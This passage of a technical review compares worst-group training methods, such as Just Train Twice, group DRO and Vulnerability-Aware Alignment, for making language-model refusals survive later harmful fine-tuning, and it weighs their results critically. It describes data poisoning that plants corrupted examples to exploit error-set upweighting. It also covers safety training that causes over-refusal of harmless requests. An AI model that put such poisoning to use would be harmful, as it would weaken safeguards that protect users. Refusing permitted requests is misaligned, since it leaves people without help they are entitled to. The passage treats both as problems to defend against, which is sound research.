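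In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the second measure. They sample several answers to each prompt, take the CVaR of the scores, and average over prompts. Every prompt gets equal weight, so a rare category counts only in proportion to its size, as in ERM. They also have a different aim, which is to serve users who want different values of $\alpha$. A hospital may want a smaller $\alpha$ than a writer of fiction, so they train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input and adjusts a small set of added weights to suit it.

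They trained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model at five values of $\alpha$ and tested it at four values in between. On a safety task with $\alpha = 0.2$, where higher scores are better, the adjustable model scored 8.54 and a model trained only for that level scored 8.58. A model trained for $\alpha = 0.9$, which is close to the ordinary average, scored only 5.57, so focusing on bad answers made a large difference in this case. That focus also lowered scores very little at higher $\alpha$ on this task. A model trained for $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 9.14 when tested at $\alpha = 0.8$, against 9.21 for a model trained for that level. The scores come from an automatic judge of harmfulness, but a separate language model acting as judge gave a broadly similar ranking.

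*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) extends the idea from one tail to the whole distribution of harm. Its training method encourages the model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. The developer can put more weight on the worst levels, and one choice of weights gives CVaR. A chance constraint applies to only one level, so the worst answers of Qwen-3.5-9B could become more harmful while the share above the cut-off stayed the same.

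## Guessing the groups from a model's errors

CVaR chooses its examples again at every step. A developer can instead choose them once, by training a model briefly, noting which training examples it gets wrong, and treating those as a guess at the neglected groups. This needs no labels for harm category or wording. The best-known versions date from 2020 and 2021 and come from work on image and short-text classifiers. Newer methods score higher, but the same idea has reappeared in language model training, with the same weakness.

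### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop after a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. These examples are the error set, $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
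4. Train a second model on the new set in the ordinary way.

The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ERM. The stopping point in step 1 matters a lot because a network that trains long enough fits every example, leaving the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

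The method relies on networks learning easy patterns first. On Waterbirds the easy pattern is the background, so waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are far more common among the early mistakes than in the training data. A model in refusal training might begin by refusing any prompt that contains a word like "poison". It would then make its early mistakes on harmful prompts in innocent language and harmless prompts that sound alarming, and a developer would want to train it more on both.

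Safety data has no class labels, so a developer would first have to define what counts as an error. One option is to let the first model answer each prompt and have a judge check whether it refuses the same prompts that the answers in the data refuse. The judge's mistakes would then enter the error set. The first model would also have to start without safety training, since a model that already refuses almost every harmful prompt would make very few errors.

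### Two related methods

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trained two models at the same time. It pushed the first towards easy patterns with generalized cross-entropy loss, $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The first model therefore learns little from hard examples.

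The second model trains with the ordinary loss, but weights each example by its relative difficulty:

$$W_i = \frac{\ell_i^{\text{first}}}{\ell_i^{\text{first}} + \ell_i^{\text{second}}}.$$

An example with a loss of 2 under the first model and 0.5 under the second has a weight of 0.8. An easy example with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 has a weight of 0.2. These weights change throughout training, whereas Just Train Twice fixes its error set in advance.

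Nam and colleagues also showed that a misleading clue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real task. They used coloured digits in which colour and digit almost always went together. A model trained to identify the digit relied on the colour and was only 50% accurate on balanced images, while a model trained to identify the colour was hardly affected by the digit and scored almost 100%. Methods of this kind should therefore work best when a group does badly because the model has learned an easy shortcut. They may help less when a refusal is fragile for other reasons.

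*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, which guesses the groups from a first model's internal representations rather than directly from its errors. It clusters the examples within each class by the similarity of their representations, then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. Sohoni and colleagues argue that this can work because a model has to treat two kinds of example alike if it represents them identically. A large gap in accuracy between the two kinds therefore means that their representations differ, so clustering may be able to separate them.

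They also point out that reweighting can correct for a group being rare but not for its inherent hardness, the error that even the best possible model would make on it. On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, compared with 90.7% for group DRO with the true groups. On CelebA it reached only 52.4%, but clustering the representations of a large pretrained image model raised this to 86.0%, as good as training with the true groups. The same change made the Waterbirds result worse, so the best representation to cluster depends on the task.

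### Results and contents of the error set

Liu and colleagues compared five methods on the three data sets that Sagawa and colleagues had used and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or not. Comments that mention a group such as Muslims or women are more often toxic in the training data, so models wrongly flag harmless ones. These were the worst-group accuracies:

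| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, but only about half of it on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and harmless comments did about as well as group DRO, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. All the methods needed group labels on a validation set to choose their settings.

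More recent methods with the same requirement now perform as well as group DRO. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method scored 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO and 83.8% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice.

Liu and colleagues afterwards used the true group labels to check which groups the examples in the error set came from. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group, and recall is the share of the worst group that the error set includes.

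| Data set | Worst group's share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

On every data set, the error set contained most of the worst group, but most of its examples came from other groups. This limits the method, because as $\lambda$ grows, the worst group's share of the training approaches its share of the error set (the precision) but never exceeds it. On MultiNLI, the figures imply that the error set was about 30% of the training data, so even a very large $\lambda$ could raise the worst group's share only from 1.0% to 2.2%. MultiNLI also had the smallest gain over ERM, at 4.7 points.

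Two further tests on Waterbirds showed that the mixture of groups in the error set mattered more than the individual examples. When Liu and colleagues swapped each example for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by 6 points when they removed all the waterbirds on water, which belong to the rarer class but are not a neglected combination. If refusals behave the same way, a developer could read the error set to learn which kinds of prompt need more training, then write new examples of those kinds.

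In refusal training, an error set collected before fine-tuning can miss the refusals that fine-tuning later removes. It contains what the model is slow to learn, but Chen and colleagues found that the lost refusals were often ones the model had learned successfully. Errors made after a trial fine-tuning run would match those refusals more closely.

### Recomputing the error set

It seems wasteful to keep an old error set while the second model improves. Liu and colleagues tried updating it with the second model's own mistakes, retuning the other settings each time. On Waterbirds, this gave:

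| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Frequent updates lowered the score by 10 points or more, while infrequent ones did no harm. Updating every 20 epochs was worse than updating every 10, so less frequent updates were not always better. The test covers only one data set.

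The examples that CVaR selected were similarly unstable. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of CVaR's tail varied between 1% and 10%, while its share of the error set was a steady 19%. At times the tail included as little as 20% of the worst group. This is probably because extra training lowers a group's loss, so the group drops out of the tail, and its loss then rises again while training concentrates on other examples. On CelebA the tail had slightly higher precision than the error set, but the best-performing $\alpha$ was below 1%, so the tail included only 13% of the worst group.

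### Regrouping by difficulty in reasoning training

A recent result seems to contradict this. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) regrouped maths problems continually during training and reported gains. It built on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others. The "group" in GRPO is this set of answers, not a subset of the data.

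Their method, Prompt-GDRO, records how often the model finds at least one correct answer in eight tries at each problem. It sorts the problems into ten bins by this rate and keeps a running average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin. Each problem's training signal is then multiplied by

$$\min\left\{ e^{\eta S_b},\; \omega_{\max} \right\},$$

where $\eta$ controls how sharply the weights respond and $\omega_{\max}$ caps them. The share of test problems solved within eight tries rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. These are averages at each run's best checkpoint. In a smaller test of worst-group accuracy, the figure rose from 33.9% with plain GRPO to 39.6%.

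Several differences from the Waterbirds experiment could explain why regrouping helped. Prompt-GDRO reweights whole bins, so one odd example has little influence. A problem changes bins only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, and the running average smooths out the remaining fluctuations. Regrouping also serves a different purpose, because a model learns little from maths problems it has mastered, so the useful problems change during training, while the birds that need extra weight stay the same.

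GRPO also differs from supervised training in how it handles problems the model can't solve. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, no answer is better than the others, and the problem contributes almost nothing to the update whatever its weight. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO put more weight on problems the model could sometimes solve than on the hardest ones. A problem with a wrong answer key would mostly do little damage, because the sampled answers would usually all be marked wrong. In supervised training, a wrong label gives one of the largest gradients.

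The gains are weak evidence for worst-group training itself. Panaganti and colleagues also tested a version that left the weights unchanged and instead sampled more answers for some bins and fewer for others, keeping the average number the same. It gained about as much. They list noisy bins and noisy rewards as open problems and leave safety to future work. Refusals would test the method on both problems, because deciding whether an answer is safe takes judgement rather than calculation.

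### Neglected or mislabelled

The main objection to all of these methods is that an error set mixes neglected examples with mislabelled ones. The same objection applies to CVaR's tail.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. By mistake, 100 of the harmless prompts, including one about how to kill a frozen computer process, are paired with refusals. The first model correctly answers all 100, so each counts as an error. It also wrongly answers 120 of the 200 harmful prompts with indirect wording, which are the neglected group, and 80 other harmful prompts. The neglected group therefore makes up 40% of the 300 errors, so the error set is a much better guess at that group than on any of the four benchmarks.

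With $\lambda = 20$, the indirectly worded prompts rise from 2% of the training data to 16%, as the developer intended. But the 100 mistaken refusals now appear 2,000 times, alongside 4,900 harmless prompts with helpful answers, so the share of harmless prompts paired with refusals rises from 2% to 29%. The second model will probably refuse more of the indirect harmful prompts, but also more harmless questions about computer processes, which a test on harmful prompts alone would not detect.

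Ambiguous prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If annotators refuse half the questions about the lethal dose of a common medicine and answer the other half, any model will disagree with many of these pairs. Repeating those pairs uses training steps without settling which answer is right.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, measured the effect by flipping a share of the Waterbirds training labels at random. These were the worst-group accuracies, including those of END, a remedy they proposed:

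| Labels flipped | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 71.0% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 56.5% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 72.6% | 6.0% | 83.2% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 66.0% | 2.7% | 81.8% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, Just Train Twice already did worse than training without it. At 30% its average accuracy was 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the second model had mostly learned the flipped labels. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, they alone fill the error set, and each is copied $\lambda$ times, the copies outnumber the correct labels once $\lambda > (1-\eta)/\eta$. This threshold is 9 at 10% noise and 4 at 20%. Learning from Failure held up on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it fell from 78.8% to 8.0% at 10% noise.

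Safety data should have fewer errors than this, but an attacker may add some on purpose. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted corrupted examples in Waterbirds and CelebA. Just Train Twice put 98 to 100% of them in its error set, compared with 95 to 97% of the rarest real group. Giving that set extra weight raised the success rate of one attack from 0% to over 97%. In the one attack they tried on GEORGE, its smallest cluster also contained nearly all the corrupted examples.

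*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a different method to find neglected examples. It reports flagging about twice as many examples as belonged to the rare groups, yet worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still rose from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. The paper argues that repeating a correct example from a common group does little harm. This is plausible, and it means that the number of extra examples in the error set matters less to a developer than how many of them are wrong.

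### Remedies for wrong labels

END, the remedy in the table above, selects examples the first model is uncertain about, regardless of their labels. A wrong label makes a correct prediction look like an error, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less sure of it. Oh and colleagues trained the first model with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, penalised overconfidence, and averaged several snapshots of the model to measure uncertainty better. With clean labels, END did slightly worse than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds.

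In the refusal example, END would probably leave out the question about the frozen process, because the model is highly confident in answering it. It would also leave out an indirectly worded harmful prompt if the model were equally confident in answering that, and such prompts may need the most attention.

Making the first model robust to noise does not help if the method still selects examples by error. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, explain that a robust model disagrees with wrong labels, so the mislabeled examples end up in the error set. They correct the labels first, replacing each one with the majority label among the examples whose representations in the model are most similar. With 10% of labels flipped on Waterbirds, one method that retrains only a network's last layer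 on its errors fell from 92.8% to 7.6%. Correcting the labels first brought it back to 89.6%.

The vote fails if the neighbours' labels are wrong too. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the rare groups, and as they raised the share flipped from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy with a version of this remedy fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds. Safety data could have a similar pattern of errors if the annotators for one language misunderstood the instructions. The vote could also remove a correct refusal for a rare harmful prompt that resembles many harmless ones.

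Another possibility is to track losses over time. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that wrong labels produce erratic losses while neglected groups have steadily high ones, so examples whose losses stay high are mostly labelled correctly. In its tests, upweighting high-loss examples beat upweighting random ones even with 20% of labels flipped. But this method is hard to rely on because, as Nam and colleagues point out, networks learn random labels late, just as they do examples that contradict a shortcut. Losses on both can stay high for a long time, and the collapse of Just Train Twice suggests that they often do.

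Removing suspect examples can work well when there are no rare groups to protect. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that removing the labels its method flagged raised average accuracy from about 72% to 89% on an image set with many human labelling errors, while removing the same number at random gave about 73%. But Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that a filter against corrupted data also discarded rare examples, lowering worst-group accuracy from 55% to 41% in one case. Combining such a filter with a method that upweights errors did not solve the problem, because a strict filter removed the rare examples and a lenient one left corrupted examples for the second model to repeat.

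The most robust recent methods avoid the ambiguity by comparing the training data with a small set of examples whose labels and groups people have checked. Jo and colleagues give a training example more weight the more closely its representation matches those of checked examples from the rare groups with the same label. A photograph of a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets a low weight because its representation differs from those of the checked waterbirds on land. With 30% of the labels flipped, this method kept 85.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while group DRO fell to 52.2% even though it had the true groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a checked set, and its method gave almost all the mislabelled rare examples a weight near zero.

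Both methods need checked examples of the groups they protect, so they cannot find a fragile kind of refusal nobody has thought of. People can at least look for candidates in an error set. In the refusal example, the set has only 300 pairs, so someone could read them all, correct the 100 mistaken refusals and notice the indirect wording before any pair is repeated 20 times.

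## Group DRO applied to refusal training

Chen and colleagues collect errors from a trial run of the later fine-tuning rather than during safety training. Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, fine-tunes a safety-trained model on stand-in data, records which safe answers the model loses, and treats those examples as one of two groups in a version of group DRO. They knew of no earlier use of distributionally robust optimization against harmful fine-tuning. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether worst-group training helps refusals survive later fine-tuning.

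### Finding the groups by rehearsal

For the rehearsal, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful examples, which were different from those in the later tests. They put safety examples with a ForgotNum above zero, meaning the model lapsed on them at least once, in the fragile group and the rest in the robust group.

This method upweights examples by error, as Just Train Twice does, but "error" now means "forgotten in a rehearsal" instead of "not yet learned". The new definition should also keep many mislabelled examples out of the fragile group, because the judge scores only the model's output, not the answer in the data. If an annotator has paired a harmful prompt with a compliant answer and the model has learned to give it, the model's output is harmful from the start, so the example can never count as forgotten. A mistaken refusal, such as the one about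 the frozen computer process, should stay out too, since neither refusing nor answering that question is harmful. The judge's own mistakes can still put examples in the fragile group.

A drawback of the same rule is that it puts prompts the model never learned to refuse into the robust group, alongside the ones that need no help. It also treats an example that failed one check the same as one that failed them all. Chen and colleagues call their partition relatively simple and suggest a continuous scale of fragility as an improvement.

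### The objective and the sampler

The safety training itself uses a loss with two parts. For each group $g$, it is

$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_g(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_g(\theta+\epsilon_g), \qquad \epsilon_g = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_g(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_g(\theta) \rVert}.$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the group's ordinary loss, and $\epsilon_g$ is a weight shift of fixed length $\rho$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest. This shift stands in for the unknown one that later fine-tuning will cause. The mixing factor $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to give safe answers and then learns to keep giving them when its weights move.

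The method minimizes the larger of the two groups' values of $f_g$. It updates the group weights as standard group DRO does, multiplying each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q f_g}$ and rescaling. (An intermediate step in the published derivation has the wrong sign and would favour the easier group, but this update and the algorithm are correct.)

Sagawa and colleagues draw every group equally often and multiply each training step by the group's weight, $q_g$. Chen and colleagues instead use $q_g$ as the probability of drawing the group, and they don't scale the steps. On average, both methods move the model in the same direction. The fragile group is much smaller than the other, but Chen and colleagues' sampler starts by drawing each group half the time, so fragile examples get extra training from the first step.

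Only the drawn group's loss is available at each step, so the algorithm divides that loss by the probability of drawing the group. This technique comes from EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. It makes the update correct on average, but the update can be erratic. For example, if $\eta_q = 0.1$ and the loss is 0.5, drawing a group that has probability 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 1.1 before rescaling, while drawing one that has probability 0.05 multiplies it by about 2.7.

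A perturbed step needs two backward passes through the model, one to find the shift and one to train. To save time, Chen and colleagues perturb each step with a probability that rises from 0 to 100%. This averages 1.5 passes per step, compared with about 2 for Vaccine and 3 for Booster, two other defences applied during safety training. These figures exclude the rehearsal, which requires an earlier round of safety training, a fine-tuning run, and repeated answers to every prompt in the safety data.

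### Why the perturbation may prevent overfitting

Plain group DRO stops working once every group's training loss is close to zero. Judging by the form of the objective, the perturbation may avoid this problem, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Let $u$ be the direction of the shift and $H_g$ the curvature of the group's loss. Then

$$\ell_g(\theta+\epsilon_g) \approx \ell_g(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla \ell_g(\theta)\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\, u^{\top} H_g\, u.$$

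When the model fits the data almost perfectly, the loss and its slope are both near zero, but the last term may not be, because the shift has length $\rho$ however small the slope is.

Suppose moving one model parameter a distance $w$ from the perfect fit raises the fragile group's loss by $4w^2$ and the robust group's by $w^2$. At the perfect fit, both plain losses are zero, so plain group DRO would leave the group weights at 0.5 each. With $\rho = 0.5$, the perturbed losses are 1 and 0.25. One update with $\eta_q = 1$ would raise the fragile group's weight to 0.68, even though the model already gives every safe answer in the data.

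Even if the weights keep moving, however, training may end at the same model. In the linear case that Zhai and colleagues analysed, with a squared loss, the curvature is the same wherever the weights are. The solution that fits every example also minimises every group's perturbed loss, so the sampler could keep favouring the fragile group without changing where training ends. Many settings of a language model's weights probably fit the safety data, and some will be less sensitive to a shift than others. Extra training on the fragile group could then lead to one where that group's refusals are more stable.

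With the usual log loss, long enough training might also bring the perturbed loss close to zero, and the weights would stop changing again. By then, though, the safe answers would withstand any shift of length $\rho$ in the direction tested, which is the purpose of the method. A developer could check this by recording each group's plain and perturbed losses. Chen and colleagues don't report these losses or show how the sampler's probabilities changed.

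### Results after later fine-tuning

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 2,000 safety examples. Chen and colleagues trained all the model's weights for five epochs, then fine-tuned it for another five on 1,000 examples from a downstream task (700 for the general instructions). The poison ratio was 10% unless the table gives a different one. Harmful scores are based on a moderation model's classifications of answers to new harmful prompts.

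| Downstream task | No defence | Best of three other defences | Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32.87% | 25.90% | 20.00% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| News topics | 33.07% | 27.29% | 21.12% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| School maths | 41.63% | 34.66% | 31.08% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| General instructions | 30.48% | 32.47% | 27.09% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
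| Film reviews, no harmful data | 23.11% | 14.54% | 12.35% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Film reviews, 20% harmful data | 38.84% | 30.28% | 25.30% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

The method had the lowest harmful score in every row, with almost no loss of task accuracy. It also reduced harm when the fine-tuning data was entirely harmless, although the rehearsal had included harmful examples. The model solved fewer than one in ten maths problems with or without the defence, so the maths result is less informative than it looks.

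The gain was smallest on general instructions, the task most similar to the Alpaca data used in the rehearsal. If rehearsal mainly protected against fine-tuning on similar tasks, that gain should have been among the largest. This is mildly encouraging for developers who cannot predict which tasks customers will fine-tune on.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Chen and colleagues say they tested on 1,000 prompts, which cannot give a score of 32.87%. Nearly all the scores in their main results are whole multiples of 1/502, which suggests a test of about 500 prompts. The margin of error on the difference between two scores would then be roughly 4 to 6 points. The gains over no defence on reviews, news and maths are well outside this margin, but the 3.4-point gain on general instructions and the 2.2-point lead over Booster on harmless data are within it. The margin covers only the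 choice of test prompts, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. In a similar experiment on Qwen-3.5-4B, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned an undefended model three times on film reviews with 10% harmful data, and its harmful score had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

The third premise is that the effect of extra training on the fragile part survives later training, and the evidence for it depends on when the advantage appears. After one epoch of fine-tuning on film reviews, the harmful score was 27.69% without a defence and 14.60% with the method. After five epochs it was 32.87% and 20.00%. Both scores rose by a little over 5 points, so the whole advantage was present after one epoch, and refusals then weakened at about the same rate. The advantage may have come from a safer model at the start or from less damage in the first epoch. Distinguishing the two would require the harmful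 score before fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the groups they had found on Llama. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the harmful score was 22.11%, against 33.07% without a defence. Here the method did seem to slow the loss of safety slightly, since the score rose by 4.4 points between the first and last epochs instead of 6.2. The result supports the idea that the same examples are fragile in different models less strongly than they claim, because they did not train Qwen with the perturbation alone or with groups from its own rehearsal. The perturbation might have produced much of the gain whatever groups they used.

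### What the groups contribute

The experiments that remove or change parts of the method are the most useful for judging worst-group training. All of them use film reviews with 10% harmful data.

| Version of the method | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 32.87% |
| Without groups | 26.42% |
| Only the robust group | 33.98% |
| Only the fragile group | 29.26% |
| Fixed sampling by inverse frequency | 28.64% |
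| Full method, 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08% |
| Full method | 20.00% |

The version without groups presumably keeps the perturbation and lowers the score by 6.4 points. Adding the groups lowers it by another 6.4, so grouping accounts for about half the total improvement. This is the best available estimate of what a worst-group objective adds in refusal training, but it comes from one task, and a 6.4-point difference is barely outside the margin of error for 500 prompts.

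It also measures what grouping adds to a perturbed loss. Chen and colleagues did not test grouping without the perturbation, which would have been ordinary group DRO with the groups from the rehearsal. If the plain losses in both groups fall close to zero during five epochs of training on 2,000 examples, grouping alone might have almost no effect. The half of the gain that seems to come from grouping would then depend on combining it with the perturbation.

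Training on the fragile group alone gave a score 4.7 points better than training on the robust group alone, although the fragile group is smaller. This fits the idea that the model learns more from fragile examples, but the difference is within the margin of error. Both did much worse than the full method, so a developer should not discard the examples that survive a rehearsal.

The most surprising result is that fixed inverse-frequency sampling, which favours the fragile group throughout training, did slightly worse than ignoring the groups and 8.6 points worse than the full method. The 8.6-point gap is hard to explain if fixed sampling gave each group half of the draws. The adaptive sampler also starts with an even split and, according to Chen and colleagues, should ideally return to one once the model has learned both groups equally well. The whole gap would then have to come from the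 middle of training or from chance.

Their description also fits a sampler that draws each group in inverse proportion to its size. If a tenth of the examples were fragile, such a sampler would draw the fragile group 90% of the time, which is almost the same as training on that group alone. The two scores, 28.64% and 29.26%, are very close. On this reading, the experiment shows that a developer can put too much weight on the fragile group, but it provides little evidence about an equal split. *GR-SAP* (2026), a later method, does use an equal split, but at a different stage. It adds synthetic safety data to downstream fine-tuning, drawing equally from easy prompts and from difficult ones (those that produced unsafe answers), even though difficult prompts usually make up less than 10% of that data.

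Swapping a tenth of the examples between the groups raised the harmful score by only 1.1 points. This tolerance of grouping errors helps the second premise, that a developer can find the fragile part beforehand, because a rehearsal can only approximate what a customer's fine-tuning will do. However, random swaps are a mild test. If 400 of the 2,000 examples are fragile and a tenth of each group moves to the other, the fragile group then has 360 fragile examples and 160 others, so it is still 69% correct. A rehearsal unlike the customer's task could make systematic errors, such as missing every fragile example in one language, which random swaps do not reproduce.

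### What the experiments leave out

Chen and colleagues designed the method to help the worse group, but the harmful score is an average over all the test prompts, and they give no separate results for the fragile and robust groups. The fall from 32.87% to 20.00% could mean that the fragile refusals now survive, or that the model became a little safer on everything but still lost the most fragile refusals. They could tell which by repeating the checks from the rehearsal after the real fine-tuning and counting how many examples the model forgets in each group. A test on new prompts would be better still, since the model has trained on the safety data.

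A model can also have a low harmful score without refusing. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares Vaccine, Booster and a combination of the two. All three versions refused every harmful prompt before harmful fine-tuning. Afterwards, the combination produced the least harmful content, with a moderation score of 0.315, but explicitly refused only 20% of the prompts. Booster alone scored 0.401 and refused 50%.

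The experiments also don't measure over-refusal, which is a more serious omission because nothing in the objective discourages it. Both groups consist of potentially harmful prompts with safe answers, so a model that refused every request would do well on both. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain refusal training of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models that Chen and colleagues used, raised refusals of difficult harmless requests from 25.7% to 78.9%, but raised refusals on another set of harmless prompts only from 10.7% to 14.4%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) similarly reports that adding too many safety examples to downstream fine-tuning made models reject harmless questions. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment may or may not cause more over-refusal than ordinary refusal training, but until someone measures this, a lower harmful score is not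 clearly an improvement.

Both models have 7 billion parameters and were released in 2023 and 2024, and 2,000 examples is very little safety training for a commercial model. With so few examples, each rare kind of request may appear only a few times, which could exaggerate the difference between fragile and robust refusals. A developer with far more data might gain less from regrouping it.

Independent tests of Vulnerability-Aware Alignment would help, but later papers tend to use other methods as baselines. *Antibody* and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) both include Vaccine, Booster and Lisa (a defence used during downstream fine-tuning). Entesari and Fazlyab compared their chance constraint with seven baselines, which did not include Vulnerability-Aware Alignment.

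A defence of this type can transfer badly. Chen and colleagues found that Vaccine and Booster lowered the harmful score by 5 and 7 points after fine-tuning on film reviews with 10% harmful data. With the same task and poison ratio, Entesari and Fazlyab found that both made Qwen-3.5-4B worse, at 60.4% for Vaccine and 49.3% for Booster, against 43.7% with no defence. The training differed in several ways. Entesari and Fazlyab trained a small set of added weights for 20 epochs, while Chen and colleagues trained all the weights for five. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment might transfer better than Vaccine and Booster did, but its published results don't show this.

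### Groups that include harmless requests

Including groups of harmless requests in the worst-group objective can help guard against over-refusal. *Not Safe for All* (2026) does this for the safety pipeline of a text-to-image system, using standard group DRO with 12 groups. Each group combines a variety of English with a toxic or benign label, such as toxic prompts in African-American English. A filter that blocked everything written in one dialect would do well on that dialect's toxic prompts but very badly on its benign ones. The benign group would then become the worst group, and training would give it more weight.

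*Not Safe for All* also uses cautious settings. Its step size is 0.01, so a group whose loss stays 1 above the others takes about 70 steps to double its weight relative to theirs. It also keeps a running average of each group's loss, as STaR-DRO does. The sampler in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment could probably use the same kind of smoothing. A developer could also add a third group to that sampler, made up of harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses after safety training. The loss on that group would rise if extra training on fragile refusals made the model too cautious.

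Wu and colleagues use groups for a different purpose. They rewrite each request in seven forms, such as role-play or translation, and treat all the versions of one request as a group. Harmful and harmless requests get the same forms, so the form gives the model no clue about whether to refuse. For each version $i$, they compute a score $s_i$ that is positive if the model leans towards refusing and negative if it leans towards answering. With $K = 3$ versions of a harmful request in each step, they add this penalty to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a constant:

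$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(s_i - \bar{s})^2 + \gamma\,\max(m - \bar{s},\, 0).$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean score, $m$ is the margin by which $\bar{s}$ should fall on the correct side of zero, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. For a harmless request, that term becomes $\gamma\max(m+\bar{s}, 0)$.

This penalty limits the worst case within a group, but it is not group DRO, because no group gains weight for doing badly. The lowest of $K$ scores is never more than $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations below their mean. If the three versions of a harmful request have a mean score of 5 and a variance of 1, the version the model is least inclined to refuse must score at least about 3.6. The model would therefore lean towards refusing all three, although the penalty does not specifically target the worst one.

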